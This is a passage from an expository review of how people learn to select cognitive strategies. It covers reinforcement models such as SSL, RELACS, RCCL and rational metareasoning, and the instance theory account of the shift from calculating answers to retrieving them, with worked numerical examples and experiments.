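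The 65% is uncertain because TTB and WADD each predicted only about 40% to 55% of this group's choices on which they differed, so a few choices could change a person's classification. Bröder and Schiffer themselves found no switch to TTB in this group. Their analysis included several more compensatory strategies, which gave those strategies more chances to fit a participant's choices. The evidence for the failure to abandon TTB is stronger.

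Bröder and Schiffer thought people deliberately work out a good strategy at the start and then follow it as a routine, without checking the result of every choice. Rieskamp objects that people who stayed in one environment kept adjusting. In the environment where WADD paid best, TTB predicted more of their choices for the first 40 trials, and WADD overtook it only later. If people had worked out the best strategy at the start, they should have used it immediately. This is a good objection to the deliberate part of the theory, but it doesn't rule out routines. The curves are averages over many people, and an average can rise smoothly even if each person switches abruptly at a different time and then follows the new strategy as a routine.

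### Why summed payoffs make people slow to switch

SSL explains the failure to abandon TTB without assuming a separate routine. Suppose TTB has an expectancy of 700, about a hundred successes' worth, and WADD has 100. The environment then reverses, so that TTB earns nothing and WADD earns 7 pence whenever the investor uses it. WADD needs 86 successes to catch up, but the investor uses it only one time in eight at first, so catching up would take about 280 trials on average.

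The investor is slow to switch to WADD because TTB has built up a large sum and he has few chances to see WADD succeed. The sum would delay him even if he used the strategies equally often, while the lack of chances affects anyone who learns only from the strategy he is using. Past success can therefore keep him using TTB for a while, even if he responds sensibly to each payoff.

SSL predicts that people switch strategies more slowly than they do. Rieskamp used his estimated parameters to simulate more trials for participants who had moved from the TTB environment to the WADD environment. In the simulation, WADD became the more likely choice only about 100 trials after the point where the real experiment ended. The participants didn't complete the switch during the experiment either, but their use of TTB fell noticeably faster than SSL predicted.

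The cause is that SSL has no forgetting. A payoff from the first trial counts as much as one from the last, which is not very plausible psychologically. Rieskamp therefore tried a version in which every expectancy shrinks by a fraction *φ* on each trial:

*q*<sub>t</sub>(*i*) = (1 − *φ*) · *q*<sub>t−1</sub>(*i*) + *I*<sub>t−1</sub>(*i*) · *r*<sub>t−1</sub>(*i*).

He estimated an average *φ* of .07, which means that a payoff loses about half its value in ten trials. Forgetting shrinks both expectancies by the same percentage, so by itself it doesn't change the probability of choosing each strategy. But it keeps the expectancies small, so new payoffs matter more. A strategy that earns 7 pence on every trial can never have an expectancy above 7/.07 = 100, however long the investor uses it. If TTB starts at 87.5 and WADD at 12.5, the investor is as biased toward TTB as he was with 700 and 100,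 but he would need only about 20 trials to switch.

The version with forgetting matched the group's gradual move away from TTB much better, but it was hardly better at predicting individual choices. Both versions gave those choices an average probability of .58, and after a penalty for the extra parameter, the original version did better for 90 of the 120 participants. Rieskamp reports much the same result in all four groups, including people whose environment changed. The evidence for forgetting therefore comes from the group's average behaviour after the reversal. People could also have moved faster than SSL predicted for another reason, such as noticing that the rules had changed, which SSL cannot represent.

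RELACS (reinforcement learning among cognitive strategies), a model that Erev and Barron published in 2005, includes forgetting from the outset. They developed it for repeated choices in which people learn what each option pays only by trying it, so its strategies are ways of using past payoffs, such as choosing whatever has done best recently. In RELACS, a strategy's value is a running average of its payoffs in which old ones fade, whereas SSL adds them all up. The difference matters most after long practice. After a thousand successes, an investor hardly reacts to one failure in SSL, but in RELACS he reacts about as strongly as he would have after fifty successes.

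### Younger and older learners

Two people in the same environment may also get different payoffs from the same strategy. *Learning to Choose* (Mata, von Helversen and Rieskamp, 2010) used SSL to compare how younger and older adults learn to select strategies. The older adults made poorer decisions overall, especially where the more demanding strategy had the highest payoff. *When Easy Comes Hard* (2011), by the same researchers, compared children with adults and found that nine- and ten-year-olds had trouble learning to use a frugal strategy where ignoring most of the information would have worked better.

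Older adults may learn well from feedback even if they use WADD less than younger adults do. If a 70-year-old makes more mistakes than a 25-year-old when adding up many cues, WADD earns her less, so an SSL learner in her position would also use it less. To separate poor learning from poor execution, researchers would need to make her use each strategy and measure how well she does, as in the choice/no-choice experiments.

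A child who goes by one cue has to ignore the others, which may take some effort. If so, the children's difficulty is less surprising than it would be if simple strategies were always easier. Bröder and Newell also question the common claim that compensatory strategies take more mental effort than strategies like TTB. Which of TTB and WADD is easier may differ from person to person.

### Does reward strengthen the strategy or something smaller?

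Suppose the investor buys share A because it has a "yes" on the best cue, and A does well. Under SSL, this reward makes him more likely to use TTB again. But the reward might only have increased his trust in that cue. He could learn to invest better by adjusting his trust in each cue separately, without ever choosing a strategy.

In *Neural Evidence for Adaptive Strategy Selection in Value-Based Decision-Making*, Gluth, Rieskamp and Büchel compared these two possibilities while scanning the brains of 24 adults. On each of 160 trials, participants saw ratings from four companies, heard a share's trend, and decided whether to buy or reject the share. All five cues counted equally toward the share's value in one half of the experiment, while only the trend mattered in the other. Participants saw the same 80 offers in both halves, though in a different order, so only the relation between the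 cues and the payoffs changed. Nobody told them about the change.

In Gluth and colleagues' version of SSL, a person can either add up all the cues or use only the trend. Each cue is worth between −2 and 2 points, depending on how good the news is. They also changed how expectancies work. To predict what a share will earn, the person multiplies her strategy's score for the share by the strategy's expectancy, then adjusts the expectancy according to how wrong the prediction was. Suppose she uses the trend, which is "very positive" and so worth 2, and the strategy's expectancy is 6. She predicts 2 × 6 = 12 points, buys the share and gets 20, so the prediction error is 8. With a learning rate of .05, the expectancy rises by .05 × 8 × 2 = .8, to 6.8.

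This version avoids SSL's ever-growing sums. The right strategy's expectancy settles around 10, because each unit of its score is worth 10 points, and the wrong strategy's expectancy falls toward 0. A person who rejects a share learns nothing from it, because she earns nothing and the model sets her prediction error to zero.

The rival model learns a separate weight for each of the five cues from the same kind of prediction error. It has as many free parameters as Gluth and colleagues' version of SSL but explained the results less well, which is evidence that people learn about strategies rather than separate cues. However, the comparison somewhat favoured SSL, because its two strategies matched the two environments exactly and it only had to learn which to use, while the rival had to learn all five weights from scratch. Participants may also have suspected that the voice and the screen would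 matter differently, which would make their behaviour look more like SSL in this task than in others.

The scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that responds to reward, followed the expected values and prediction errors calculated from SSL. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex was associated with how hard the decision was. Activity in the areas that process sight and sound also depended on whether the person's inferred strategy used what she saw or heard. This suggests that people who learned to go by the trend stopped attending to the ratings, rather than attending to them and leaving them out of the final sum. People could still have learned a separate weight for each cue, because someone who had gradually learned to give all four ratings a weight near zero might also stop attending to them.

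Held, Vermeylen and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning of adaptive control strategies*, tried to remove the smaller things that reward could strengthen. Their 415 participants saw words and judged either whether the thing named was bigger than a basketball or whether it was alive. The colour showed which judgement to make, and both tasks used the same two keys. If the left key means "smaller" in one task and "alive" in the other, "mouse" needs the left key in both and is congruent. If the left key instead means "smaller" and "not alive", "mouse" needs a different key in each task and is incongruent. People are slower and make more mistakes on incongruent words because the task they are supposed to ignore requires the other key.

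One group got larger rewards mainly for correct answers to incongruent words, and the other mainly for correct answers to congruent words. In the first experiment, correct answers to the favoured kind of word earned 5 cents instead of 1 on 90% of trials, compared with 10% for the other kind. Because no word appeared twice in the main analysis and the rewards didn't favour either key, participants could learn from the rewards only how to deal with a kind of conflict, not which word or key to prefer.

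Across three experiments, people whose rewards favoured incongruent words showed a smaller accuracy gap between congruent and incongruent words. So reward can apparently strengthen even a general way of controlling attention. The effect was small, at .038 on the scale of the statistical model, with a 95% interval from .009 to .067. When Held and colleagues combined the experiments by meta-analysis, the interval extended to zero. Response times did not differ reliably, and any difference was in the opposite direction from the one expected.

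Reward worked better when people could associate it with particular words. When participants saw all the words again in the second half of one experiment, the effect was .103 for words that had earned the high reward before, compared with a nonsignificant .026 for words of the same kind that had not. The intervals around these estimates overlap, so the true difference could be smaller than it looks. Held and colleagues conclude that people can learn general control settings from reward but learn the value of specific things more readily. They suggest treating this as a credit assignment problem, in which a reward can be credited to a particular response or to a more general setting, perhaps at different speeds.

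This gives SSL some support, but a control setting is not a full strategy like TTB. In an exploratory analysis, Held and colleagues found that the groups differed mainly in how far they raised their threshold for responding once they had noticed whether a word was congruent. That is closer to Bröder and Newell's single adjustable process than to a choice between procedures. The rewards may also have worked partly as reminders to pay attention. Held and colleagues reply that a reminder should have made people more careful on every word, but the effect depended on the kind of word.

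That dependence is a problem for SSL too. Suppose a participant can either answer at once or wait until the conflict is resolved. SSL gives each strategy a single expectancy for all words, so under SSL she can learn to wait more often overall, but not to wait only for incongruent words.

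## Learning which strategy suits which problem

To wait only on incongruent words, a participant needs feature-based selection, which means learning to choose a suitable strategy from a problem's visible features. How much this helps depends on how varied the problems are. Suppose an investor chooses between two shares at a time. In 60% of pairs one cue is far better than the rest, and in the other 40% all the cues are about equally good. The table gives invented rates at which he picks the better share.

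| Strategy | One dominant cue (60% of pairs) | Cues about equal (40% of pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always TTB | 90% | 50% | 74% |
| Always WADD | 60% | 90% | 72% |
| Whichever suits the pair | 90% | 90% | 90% |

TTB is better on average, so an investor who learned only averages would do best to use it every time, even though it would be the wrong strategy for two pairs out of five. Even a rough way of telling the pairs apart would help. If he recognised the kind of pair four times out of five, he would still pick the better share 83% of the time. But he has to recognise the kind of pair from the cues before he chooses a strategy, and nobody tells him which features to look at.

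### Past success and the look of a problem

Lovett and Anderson (1995), in *Making Heads or Tails out of Selecting Problem-Solving Strategies*, used a puzzle in which the first move reveals the player's strategy. The player must match the length of a target stick by adding and subtracting three sticks of different lengths, using each as often as she likes. She can undershoot, by starting with a stick shorter than the target and adding to it, or overshoot, by starting with a longer stick and subtracting from it.

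To isolate the effect of past success, the experiment made the two strategies look equally promising on all 90 puzzles. For some of the 68 students, one strategy worked 80% of the time and the other 20%, and for the rest the split was 60/40. The computer controlled which strategy worked by changing the sticks by a pixel or two, and no student noticed.

When exactly one strategy solved each puzzle, students came to choose the better one about as often as it worked, on roughly 80% of puzzles in one condition and 60% in the other. This is called probability matching, and it produces fewer correct first choices than always starting with the better strategy. In the 80/20 group, always starting with the better strategy would be right first time on 80% of puzzles, while matching would be right on .8 × .8 + .2 × .2 = 68%. Not everyone matched, however. Three students in this group chose the better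 strategy on at least 43 of the last 45 puzzles, which is very unlikely for someone who is matching.

In Lovett and Anderson's model, a student estimates a strategy's chance of success as

(*α* + *s*) / (*α* + *β* + *s* + *f*),

where *s* and *f* are the successes and failures she has had with it, and *α* and *β* stand for the successes and failures she assumes before she starts. If both are 1, a strategy that worked on 8 of 10 puzzles gets 9/12 = .75, and so does a strategy that worked on 2 of 2. In SSL the first strategy would have earned four times as much expectancy as the second, simply because she used it more. The model then adds random noise to each estimate and picks the strategy with the higher result.

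In puzzles outside this experiment, one stick is usually closer to the target than the others, and people tend to start with it because it seems to get them nearest the goal. Lovett and Anderson's *History of success and current context in problem solving* (1996) treats past success and the apparent promise of each move as jointly affecting what people choose. A student might therefore overshoot on a puzzle where the long stick is very close to the target, even though undershooting has worked better for her so far.

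### Looking for new features after poor results

The closeness of a stick to the target can also mislead a student, who then has to find out that she is attending to the wrong feature. Lovett and Schunn (2000), in *The Importance of Frameworks for Directing Empirical Questions*, defend a theory of how this happens, RCCL (represent, construct, choose, learn), which they had proposed the year before. The student represents the puzzle by a few features, such as which stick is closest to the target. She constructs strategies from these features, such as "start with the closest stick". She chooses among the strategies by how well they have worked, and learns new success rates as she uses them. If all of them work badly, she adds or drops a feature and constructs new strategies.

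In RCCL, a student learns success rates only for strategies she has constructed. Suppose undershooting solves 70% of puzzles, while starting with the closest stick solves only half. A student who thinks in terms of closeness learns that her strategy works half the time. She keeps no record for undershooting in general, so she can't find out how well it works until poor results make her give up on closeness.

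Goodie and Fantino objected that RCCL made few new predictions and was too loose to test. Lovett and Schunn replied that it was a framework for building models, and that it had led them to look for sudden changes in strategy that the critics had missed in their own data. In the critics' experiment, participants saw a coloured square and then chose one of two colours. One participant matched the square every time for half the experiment. After that, he mostly matched it when it had the more reliable colour, and chose at random otherwise. RCCL predicts such changes, and averages would hide them. But the critics had a point, because a theory that doesn't specify which feature a person will try next, or when, can fit almost any sudden change.

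*Task representation and individual differences affect strategy selection and problem-solving performance* (2025) reported the first replication in more than 25 years of the original building-sticks test of RCCL, with 100 students. During 80 training puzzles, the closest stick was the right start 80% of the time for some students and 50% for others, and the better strategy solved 70% of the puzzles for some and 50% for others. Before and after training, the students made only the first move on ten test puzzles, without feedback. At first they relied heavily on closeness. Each step on a five-step scale of how strongly closeness favoured a strategy multiplied the odds of their choosing it by 2.8. After training, closeness had less effect on students for whom it had been useless, and students for whom one strategy had worked more often chose that strategy more.

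RCCL implies that students should drop a useless feature altogether, but the students did not. When closeness was useless but one strategy solved 70% of puzzles, each step in closeness still multiplied the odds by about 1.6 after training. If some students had dropped the feature and others had kept it, their reliance on closeness should have formed two clusters, but it formed a single cluster centred above zero. Two clusters could blur into one with only ten test puzzles per student, but the results look more like people gradually giving a feature less weight.

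RCCL also predicts that people who do badly will try more ways of seeing the problem. The replication measured this by plotting how often each student chose the closest stick and how often she chose the designated better strategy in each of four blocks of 20 puzzles. Students for whom neither helped moved a total distance of .71 across this plot, compared with .58 for the others. This is weak evidence, since a student who picked at random between the two starting sticks would move about .6. However, the students for whom neither helped started with the right stick 64% of the time, when closeness and past success could have given them only 50%. They had presumably found something else to go by, perhaps by working out a few moves ahead.

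### Predicting what a strategy will earn and how long it will take

Lieder and Griffiths give a mathematical account of how features could gain and lose weight. In their model, a learner looks at the features of a problem and predicts two things about each strategy: the reward it will bring and the time it will take. She then estimates the value of using strategy *s* on problem *x* as

*V*(*s*, *x*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> *a*<sub>s,k</sub> · *f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) − *c* · Σ<sub>k</sub> *b*<sub>s,k</sub> · *f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*).

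Here *f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) is the *k*th feature of the problem, such as the number of cues. The weight *a*<sub>s,k</sub> is how much that feature adds to the reward she expects from the strategy, and *b*<sub>s,k</sub> is how much it adds to the running time. The first sum is the predicted reward, the second is the predicted running time, and *c* is how much a second of her time is worth. If answers can only be right or wrong, the model converts the first sum into a probability of being right.

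While she works on one problem, she can't earn points on the next, so the model sets *c* to her reward rate, the number of points she earns per second. She has to learn this rate too. In one of the simulations, she starts with an estimate of 1 point per second, which is given the same weight as one minute of experience. If she then earns 3 points per second for four minutes, her estimate becomes (1 × 1 + 4 × 3)/5 = 2.6 points per second.

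Suppose a careful strategy would earn her 60 points on a gamble in 20 seconds, and a quick one 40 points in 5 seconds. If we subtract 1 point per second, the careful strategy is worth 60 − 20 = 40 and the quick one 40 − 5 = 35. If we subtract 2.6 points per second, they are worth 8 and 27, so she should switch to the quick strategy, even though the points and time for each strategy haven't changed. Subtracting points for time makes sense only if finishing early lets her earn something else. A student who must stay in the exam hall until the bell gains nothing by saving time on the last question.

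After each problem, she compares the reward and time with her predictions and adjusts the weights for the strategy she used. She keeps a range of plausible values for each weight, which narrows as she gains experience. The model also selects which features to use.

If she always picked the strategy with the highest estimated value, she might never discover that another was better. The model avoids this through Thompson sampling. For each strategy, she draws each weight at random from the values she considers plausible and calculates *V* from those weights. She then picks the strategy with the highest *V*. Suppose she estimates that TTB is worth 5, with a standard deviation of 1, and WADD is worth 4, with a standard deviation of 3. WADD will come out ahead about 38% of the time, so she will keep trying it. If both standard deviations later shrink to .3, it will come out ahead less than 1%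 of the time. She therefore explores less as she learns, whereas the noise in Lovett and Anderson's model doesn't depend on how much a student knows.

The model weighs each strategy's benefits against its drawbacks, an approach that earlier researchers had abandoned as too slow. This takes only a few multiplications and additions per strategy, using weights learned beforehand. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that a simple neural network could do it in a fraction of a second. This shows only that the brain could work this way.

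### Choosing how to sort a list

Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues first tested the model on sorting in *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection* (2014), and Lieder and Griffiths later reported the experiment in full. One hundred participants learned two ways of putting a list of numbers in ascending order. Cocktail sort goes back and forth along the list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort combines short sorted lists into longer ones. Cocktail sort is quick if the list is short or nearly in order, but very slow if it is long and nearly reversed, because numbers move only one place at a time.

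Lieder and Griffiths estimated from pilot studies how long people take to make each comparison and move. Given those times and textbook counts of the steps, sorting a completely reversed list of 64 numbers would take about 17 minutes with cocktail sort and 7 with merge sort.

Participants practised on 11 lists, with the computer dictating the method and allowing only correct steps. They then chose a method for each of 18 new lists without feedback, knowing they would have to carry out one of their choices. The long lists in this part had at least 49 numbers, while no practice list had more than 32, so participants couldn't repeat what had worked on an identical list.

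Participants chose merge sort for 81.67% of the long, nearly reversed lists, where it was faster. They chose it for 29.83% of the long lists that were nearly in order and 27% of the short ones. Overall, 83% of participants chose merge sort more often where it was better than where it was worse. The model predicted this pattern for 70.5% of simulated participants.

The simulated context-free models, SSL and RELACS, failed because they keep only one value for each method. Cocktail sort was faster on most of the practice lists, so its average was better, and the models had no way to prefer merge sort for only the long reversed lists. Lieder and Griffiths tried rewarding the simulated learners for correctness, correctness minus time, and correctness per second, but none of these helped. They acknowledge that SSL would find the right method if it learned about each kind of list separately, but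 someone would first have to label each list by kind.

SCADS, a model of children's arithmetic, divides problems into categories. When the researchers gave it categories designed for this experiment, one version succeeded for 59% of simulated participants. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for using problem features than for Lieder and Griffiths's particular way of using them.

Participants also did better than the model, perhaps because they understood how the methods worked. Someone who has moved a number through a reversed list one place at a time can see that a list twice as long would take much more work. She could choose merge sort for that reason, without learning any weights from her practice times.

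### Learning how much to think

The sorting experiment couldn't show whether people learn the value of their time, so Lieder and Griffiths tested this with gambles. In one experiment, 100 participants had four minutes per block to win as many points as possible. They could study a set of gambles, pick one without looking, or skip to the next set. A quarter of the sets contained only payoffs of about 1,000 points, and another quarter contained only losses of about 1,000. The rest had payoffs between −1,000 and 1,000 or between −10 and 10. Each set had a label showing its range of payoffs.

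The best approach was to pick blindly when all the payoffs were great and skip everything else, including the high-stakes gambles. Suppose each set takes 2 seconds to click through. One in four is worth 1,000 points, so this approach earns 1,000 points every 8 seconds, or 125 per second. A participant who studies a high-stakes gamble for 20 seconds gives up 2,500 points for a payoff of at most 1,000.

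Participants moved in this direction. They looked at one or more payoffs in 37% of the sets before training and in 19% afterwards. Their average reward per decision didn't change reliably, but they earned more per second because they decided faster. They also learned to choose at random mainly when all the payoffs were great, which boredom alone would not easily explain.

Boredom could still explain why participants looked less, so in the next experiment Lieder and Griffiths made thinking more worthwhile as time went on. They recruited 201 people and analysed data from 144, excluding those who later answered questions about the payoffs poorly. Participants first played in a virtual casino where high-stakes games made small ones a waste of time. The high-stakes games then disappeared, leaving small games worth up to 10 points and games in which participants could only lose.

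From the first block after this change to the last, participants increased the share of small games they studied from 49.1% to 58.95%. They also opened more pieces of information per small game, an average of 6.42, up from 4.97, and fewer in the games that could only lose, which bored participants would not have done.

The information participants opened is better evidence than their rise in earnings that they had learned where thinking was worthwhile. Their losses fell from 2.00 points per second to 1.16, but they also slowed from 12.86 decisions per minute to 8.32. They had to pick a gamble to move on, and in most of the games they could only lose points, so they could have lost points more slowly just by taking longer to choose. Better choices therefore can't account for the whole improvement.

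### One strategy may be enough for mixed problems

The most direct way to test whether people choose strategies by their average success or by the features of each problem is to use an environment where both strategies are right equally often but never on the same problem. A learner who sticks to one strategy, or mixes them without regard to the problem, will be right half the time. Lieder and Griffiths, in *When to use which heuristic*, tried this with 120 people who made 30 loan decisions each. Participants were right 64.6% of the time, which beats chance, but they didn't improve reliably over the experiment.

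In the 2017 paper, Lieder and Griffiths gave 100 new participants 100 decisions each and more reliable feedback. Accuracy was 76.2% overall and rose from 70.4% in the first ten decisions to 80.4% in the last ten. All the improvement came on problems where TTB was right. Since 73% of participants were right on their first decision, they must have had much of their skill before the experiment.

Lieder and Griffiths concede that participants may have used a single strategy that worked on both kinds of problem. One such strategy is to convert each cue's validity to odds and multiply the odds, instead of adding up the validities. Suppose a cue with a validity of .90 favours company A, and cues with validities of .63, .60 and .57 favour B. WADD picks B, by 1.80 to .90. But the first cue gives odds of 9 to 1 for A, while the other three together give only about 3.4 to 1 for B, so A is the better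 choice, which is also the one TTB picks. If the cues for B instead have validities of .87 and .85, they give odds of about 38 to 1, so B is the better choice, which is also the one WADD picks.

With the validities in this experiment, multiplying odds gives the same answer as TTB on every problem where TTB was right, and the same answer as WADD on many of the others. People can do well without exact arithmetic if they learn to ignore cues that are barely better than chance, and they will then seem to be switching between TTB and WADD. The experiment therefore rules out the idea that people learn only the average success of those two strategies, but it doesn't show that they choose between them by the features of each problem.

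### Features and strategies supplied in advance

Lieder and Griffiths supplied the features in all these simulations. For sorting, they used the length of the list, a measure of how sorted it already was, and powers and logarithms of both, because computer scientists know that these determine how long the two methods take. The simulated learner had to select from these features, which is much easier than noticing that order might matter. RCCL addresses the harder problem but doesn't explain where new features come from.

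The researchers also taught participants both sorting methods and made them practise each one. Outside the laboratory, a person may never try the less familiar method enough to learn how well it works. Thompson sampling would lead her to try it, but the sorting results provide little evidence about whether people explore this way. When Lieder and Griffiths removed exploration from the model, it could still reproduce those results, but not the results of the two experiments on how much to think. The evidence for exploration therefore comes from those two experiments. It is indirect, and other ways of exploring might have reproduced the results equally well.

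The more elaborate model doesn't always fit better, either. When Lieder and Griffiths applied it to Rieskamp and Otto's data, where one strategy was best throughout, its prediction error was more than twice SSL's. They reasonably point out that the comparison assumes people use only TTB and WADD. But when the same strategy is best for every problem, a learner gains little by tracking the problems' features, and SSL describes people at least as well.

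Even a perfect fit would not show that people calculate predicted rewards, predicted times and a reward rate. Someone following the rule "use merge sort if the list is long and backwards" would make the same choices on the 18 test lists, and so would someone who remembered a slow practice list that looked similar. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by changing the value of participants' time after they had learned both methods. A person who had learned separate predictions for reward and time should adjust at once, while a person with a fixed rule would need new experience with the methods.

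Some useful features describe the learner rather than the problem. When Lieder and Griffiths simulated a child learning to add, one feature was how strongly she associated the sum with an answer in her memory. She learned to rely more on memory when this association was strong and to count when it was weak. Each answer she produced also strengthened an association, so the feature that guided her choice changed as she practised.

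## The shift from calculating an answer to remembering it

A child who practises addition comes to remember more of the answers, so retrieval becomes a better strategy even if nobody rewards her for using it. Adults have known since childhood that 4 + 3 is 7, so psychologists can't study this shift from the beginning in adults with ordinary addition. They use alphabet arithmetic instead, in which people add numbers to letters. For example, D + 3 = G, because G is three letters after D. Adults know the alphabet, but hardly any remember what D + 3 is, so at first they count "E, F, G", much as a child counts on from four.

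In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, Logan (1988) had adults judge whether equations such as A + 2 = C were true. The 80 equations, half of them false, combined ten letters with the numbers 2 to 5. The adults saw each equation 72 times over 12 sessions.

People new to this task take about 400 to 500 milliseconds longer for each extra letter they have to count. By the twelfth session, the number they were adding made almost no difference to how long they took. Logan and Klapp then gave the participants equations from the half of the alphabet they had not practised, and each extra letter again added about 400 milliseconds. The participants had apparently learned the answers to particular equations without becoming much better at counting through the alphabet.

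### A race between memories

Logan explains this change with instance theory. He assumes that when a person attends to a problem, she stores a record of what she did with it, and when she attends to it again, she retrieves what she stored, whether or not she means to do either. He also assumes that she keeps each encounter as a separate trace, or instance, rather than merging them into one stronger memory.

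The next time she sees D + 3, she starts to count while all her traces of D + 3 start to come back, and she gives whichever answer arrives first. In this theory, she gets faster with practice because she has more traces that could come back first. Neither counting nor the retrieval of any single trace speeds up.

Suppose that counting takes 4, 6 or 8 seconds and that a trace takes 2, 4 or 6 seconds to come back, with each of the three times equally likely. These numbers are invented, but they show what happens as traces build up:

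| Traces from earlier encounters | Average time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 s | 1.6 s |
| 1 | 3.8 s | 1.5 s |
| 3 | 2.6 s | 1.0 s |
| 7 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s |

She answers slowly only if counting and all of the traces are slow. A single trace takes 6 seconds a third of the time, but seven traces all take 6 seconds only once in 2,187 trials. Slow answers therefore become rare, which reduces both the average and the spread of her answer times. The first trace saves her 2.2 seconds, while the last four together save only half a second because she is already close to a trace's fastest time.

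Large early gains followed by ever smaller ones are typical of practice. Psychologists usually describe them with the power law of practice,

*T* = *a* + *b* · *N*<sup>−*c*</sup>,

where *T* is the average time on the *N*th encounter, *a* is the time a person approaches after endless practice, *b* is how much she can improve, and *c* is how fast she does so. In the curve Logan fitted to the true equations with +2, the average time falls from about 2.4 seconds on the first encounter to 1.4 on the tenth and 0.9 on the seventy-second.

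The race produces this law. Suppose the probability that a trace has not come back by time *t* is exp[−(*t*/*m*)<sup>*k*</sup>], where *m* and *k* are positive constants. If traces come back independently, we multiply the probabilities to find the chance that none of *n* traces has arrived:

exp[−*n* · (*t*/*m*)<sup>*k*</sup>] = exp[−(*n*<sup>1/*k*</sup> · *t*/*m*)<sup>*k*</sup>].

This is the original curve with every time divided by *n*<sup>1/*k*</sup>, so the average and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor. If *k* is 2, four traces halve both. Logan proves a similar result for a broad class of distributions. The proof doesn't strictly apply while counting is still in the race, because counting times have their own distribution, but the power law fitted his simulations almost perfectly even then.

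Other theories of skill also predicted the power law for average times, but only instance theory predicted that the standard deviation would follow a power law with the same exponent. Logan's data fitted this prediction fairly well, both in alphabet arithmetic and in a task where people judged whether strings of letters were words.

The curve did not fit the equations with +5, because around the 24th encounter people suddenly began to improve faster than it predicted. Several of them said they had deliberately memorised these equations because they were the hardest. Logan tried the task himself and remembered that G + 5 = L by thinking of his own name, Gordon Logan. Fitting separate curves before and after the 24th encounter reduced the typical error of the fit for true equations from 206 milliseconds to 90. Logan could still describe this as a shift from calculation to memory, but these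 people had chosen to memorise the equations and had not just built up traces as a by-product of counting.

Each success might strengthen a single link between D + 3 and G rather than leave a separate trace. This would also explain why practice helps only with the equations a person has practised. To test this, Logan showed people the same strings of letters repeatedly. Some always judged whether a string was a word. Others alternated between this and judging whether they could pronounce it. Those who alternated gained less speed from repetition, at least compared with those who always made word judgements, but they estimated just as accurately how often they had seen each string.

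Participants had therefore kept a record of encounters that did little to speed up their answers. This counts against theories in which conflicting judgements cancel out in a single link. As Logan acknowledges, people could still have both a link that makes them faster and separate traces from which they judge how often they have seen something.

### Remembering while calculating, or instead of it

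Instance theory implies that people calculate and remember at the same time. They might instead do only one on each trial, producing a mixture of calculated and remembered answers across trials. In the invented race, counting takes 6 seconds on average and retrieving a single trace takes 4, but the race between them takes only 3.8 because when one is slow, the other is sometimes fast. A mixture would average between 4 and 6 seconds.

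Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues write in *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks* that Compton and Logan concluded in 1991 that a race between counting and remembering fitted their alphabet-arithmetic results well. Their participants reported remembering more answers as training went on, and more often when adding larger numbers. A race explains this because a longer count gives memory more time to finish first. But people who either counted or remembered, without doing both at once, could show the same pattern if they used memory only for equations that would take long to count.

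In *Bending the Power Law*, Rickard (1997) argued that people choose one strategy on each trial. Most steps of a calculation require remembering something, such as what 17 − 4 is, and in his model a person can complete only one retrieval at a time. Retrieving the whole answer therefore competes with retrieving the result of the first step, and whichever becomes active enough first suppresses the other. People calculate at first because the steps are familiar. Each calculation also strengthens the link from the problem to its answer, until they retrieve the answer directly instead.

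Rickard tested this model with an invented operation, written #. To work out 4 # 17, participants subtracted 4 from 17 to get 13, added 1 to get 14, and added 17 to get 31. They practised 12 problems, seeing each one 90 times over five sessions. Some of the problems gave the answer and asked for the second number. On a third of the trials, participants then reported whether they had calculated or remembered the answer.

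Of the 19 people who completed training, 18 shifted from calculating answers to remembering them. By about the 60th exposure to each problem, these 18 reported remembering the answer on nearly every trial. For 41% of the problems, they reported always calculating up to some point and always remembering after it.

If people choose one strategy at a time, the power law should fail while they are switching. Suppose someone takes an average of 6 seconds to calculate an answer and 1.5 seconds to remember it, each with a standard deviation of half a second. When she uses each strategy half the time, her average is 3.75 seconds, but the standard deviation is 2.3 seconds because her times fall into two widely separated groups. Her times therefore vary much more midway through the switch than at the start or end. The race in instance theory predicts that variability declines steadily instead.

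In Rickard's results, neither the averages nor the standard deviations followed a power law overall, and the standard deviations deviated more. The average fell more steeply than the standard deviation in 16 of the 18 participants, although instance theory predicts the same rate for both. When Rickard separated calculated from remembered answers, each set of times came much closer to its own power law. His model and instance theory fit equally well by the usual measure, and his had nine adjustable parameters while instance theory had five. But his model removed the systematic errors, which matters more here than the overall fit.

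The separation relied on participants' reports, and Rickard had to infer the strategy on the trials between reports. The speedup in calculated answers is also not evidence against a race between calculation and memory. In a race, participants give a calculated answer only when calculation finishes first. As memory improves, only the quickest calculations finish first, so calculated answers would get faster even if calculation itself did not.

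The nineteenth participant provides better evidence on this point. He reported calculating almost every answer throughout the five sessions, and his times followed a single power law without the bend the others showed. He was one of the fastest at the beginning and the slowest at the end. He is only one person, but if his reports are right, people can get much faster at calculation itself, which Logan's original theory doesn't allow.

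*The temporal dynamics of strategy execution in cognitive skill learning* later introduced a task that reveals, without relying on people's reports, which strategy they used on every trial and how long each step took. The results favoured the view that people choose between retrieving the answer and carrying out the first step of the calculation, rather than running the two as independent processes in a race. People became slower to start calculating on the trials just before they first remembered an answer correctly. This would make sense if retrieval was already interfering with the first step but was still too weak to win. In an independent race, a strengthening memory should not delay the start of a calculation.

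People also sometimes abandoned a calculation partway through because they remembered the answer. If the calculation consisted of several retrievals, the limit of one retrieval at a time seemed to apply to its later steps too. If the steps involved only simple perception and movement, people could do some of the later ones while retrieving the answer. People's ability to calculate while retrieving an answer may therefore depend on how much the calculation relies on memory. Counting through the alphabet is an intermediate case, because a person has to remember each next letter but has known the order for years.

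### Whether people go on counting

Logan and Rickard agree that people mostly stop calculating, but Thevenot and colleagues argue that people may just count faster. They point out that Logan and Klapp's main evidence for retrieval was that each extra letter added an average of only 45 milliseconds to response times at the end of training. That seemed much too fast for counting, because people take about 125 milliseconds per letter to recite the alphabet silently or aloud.

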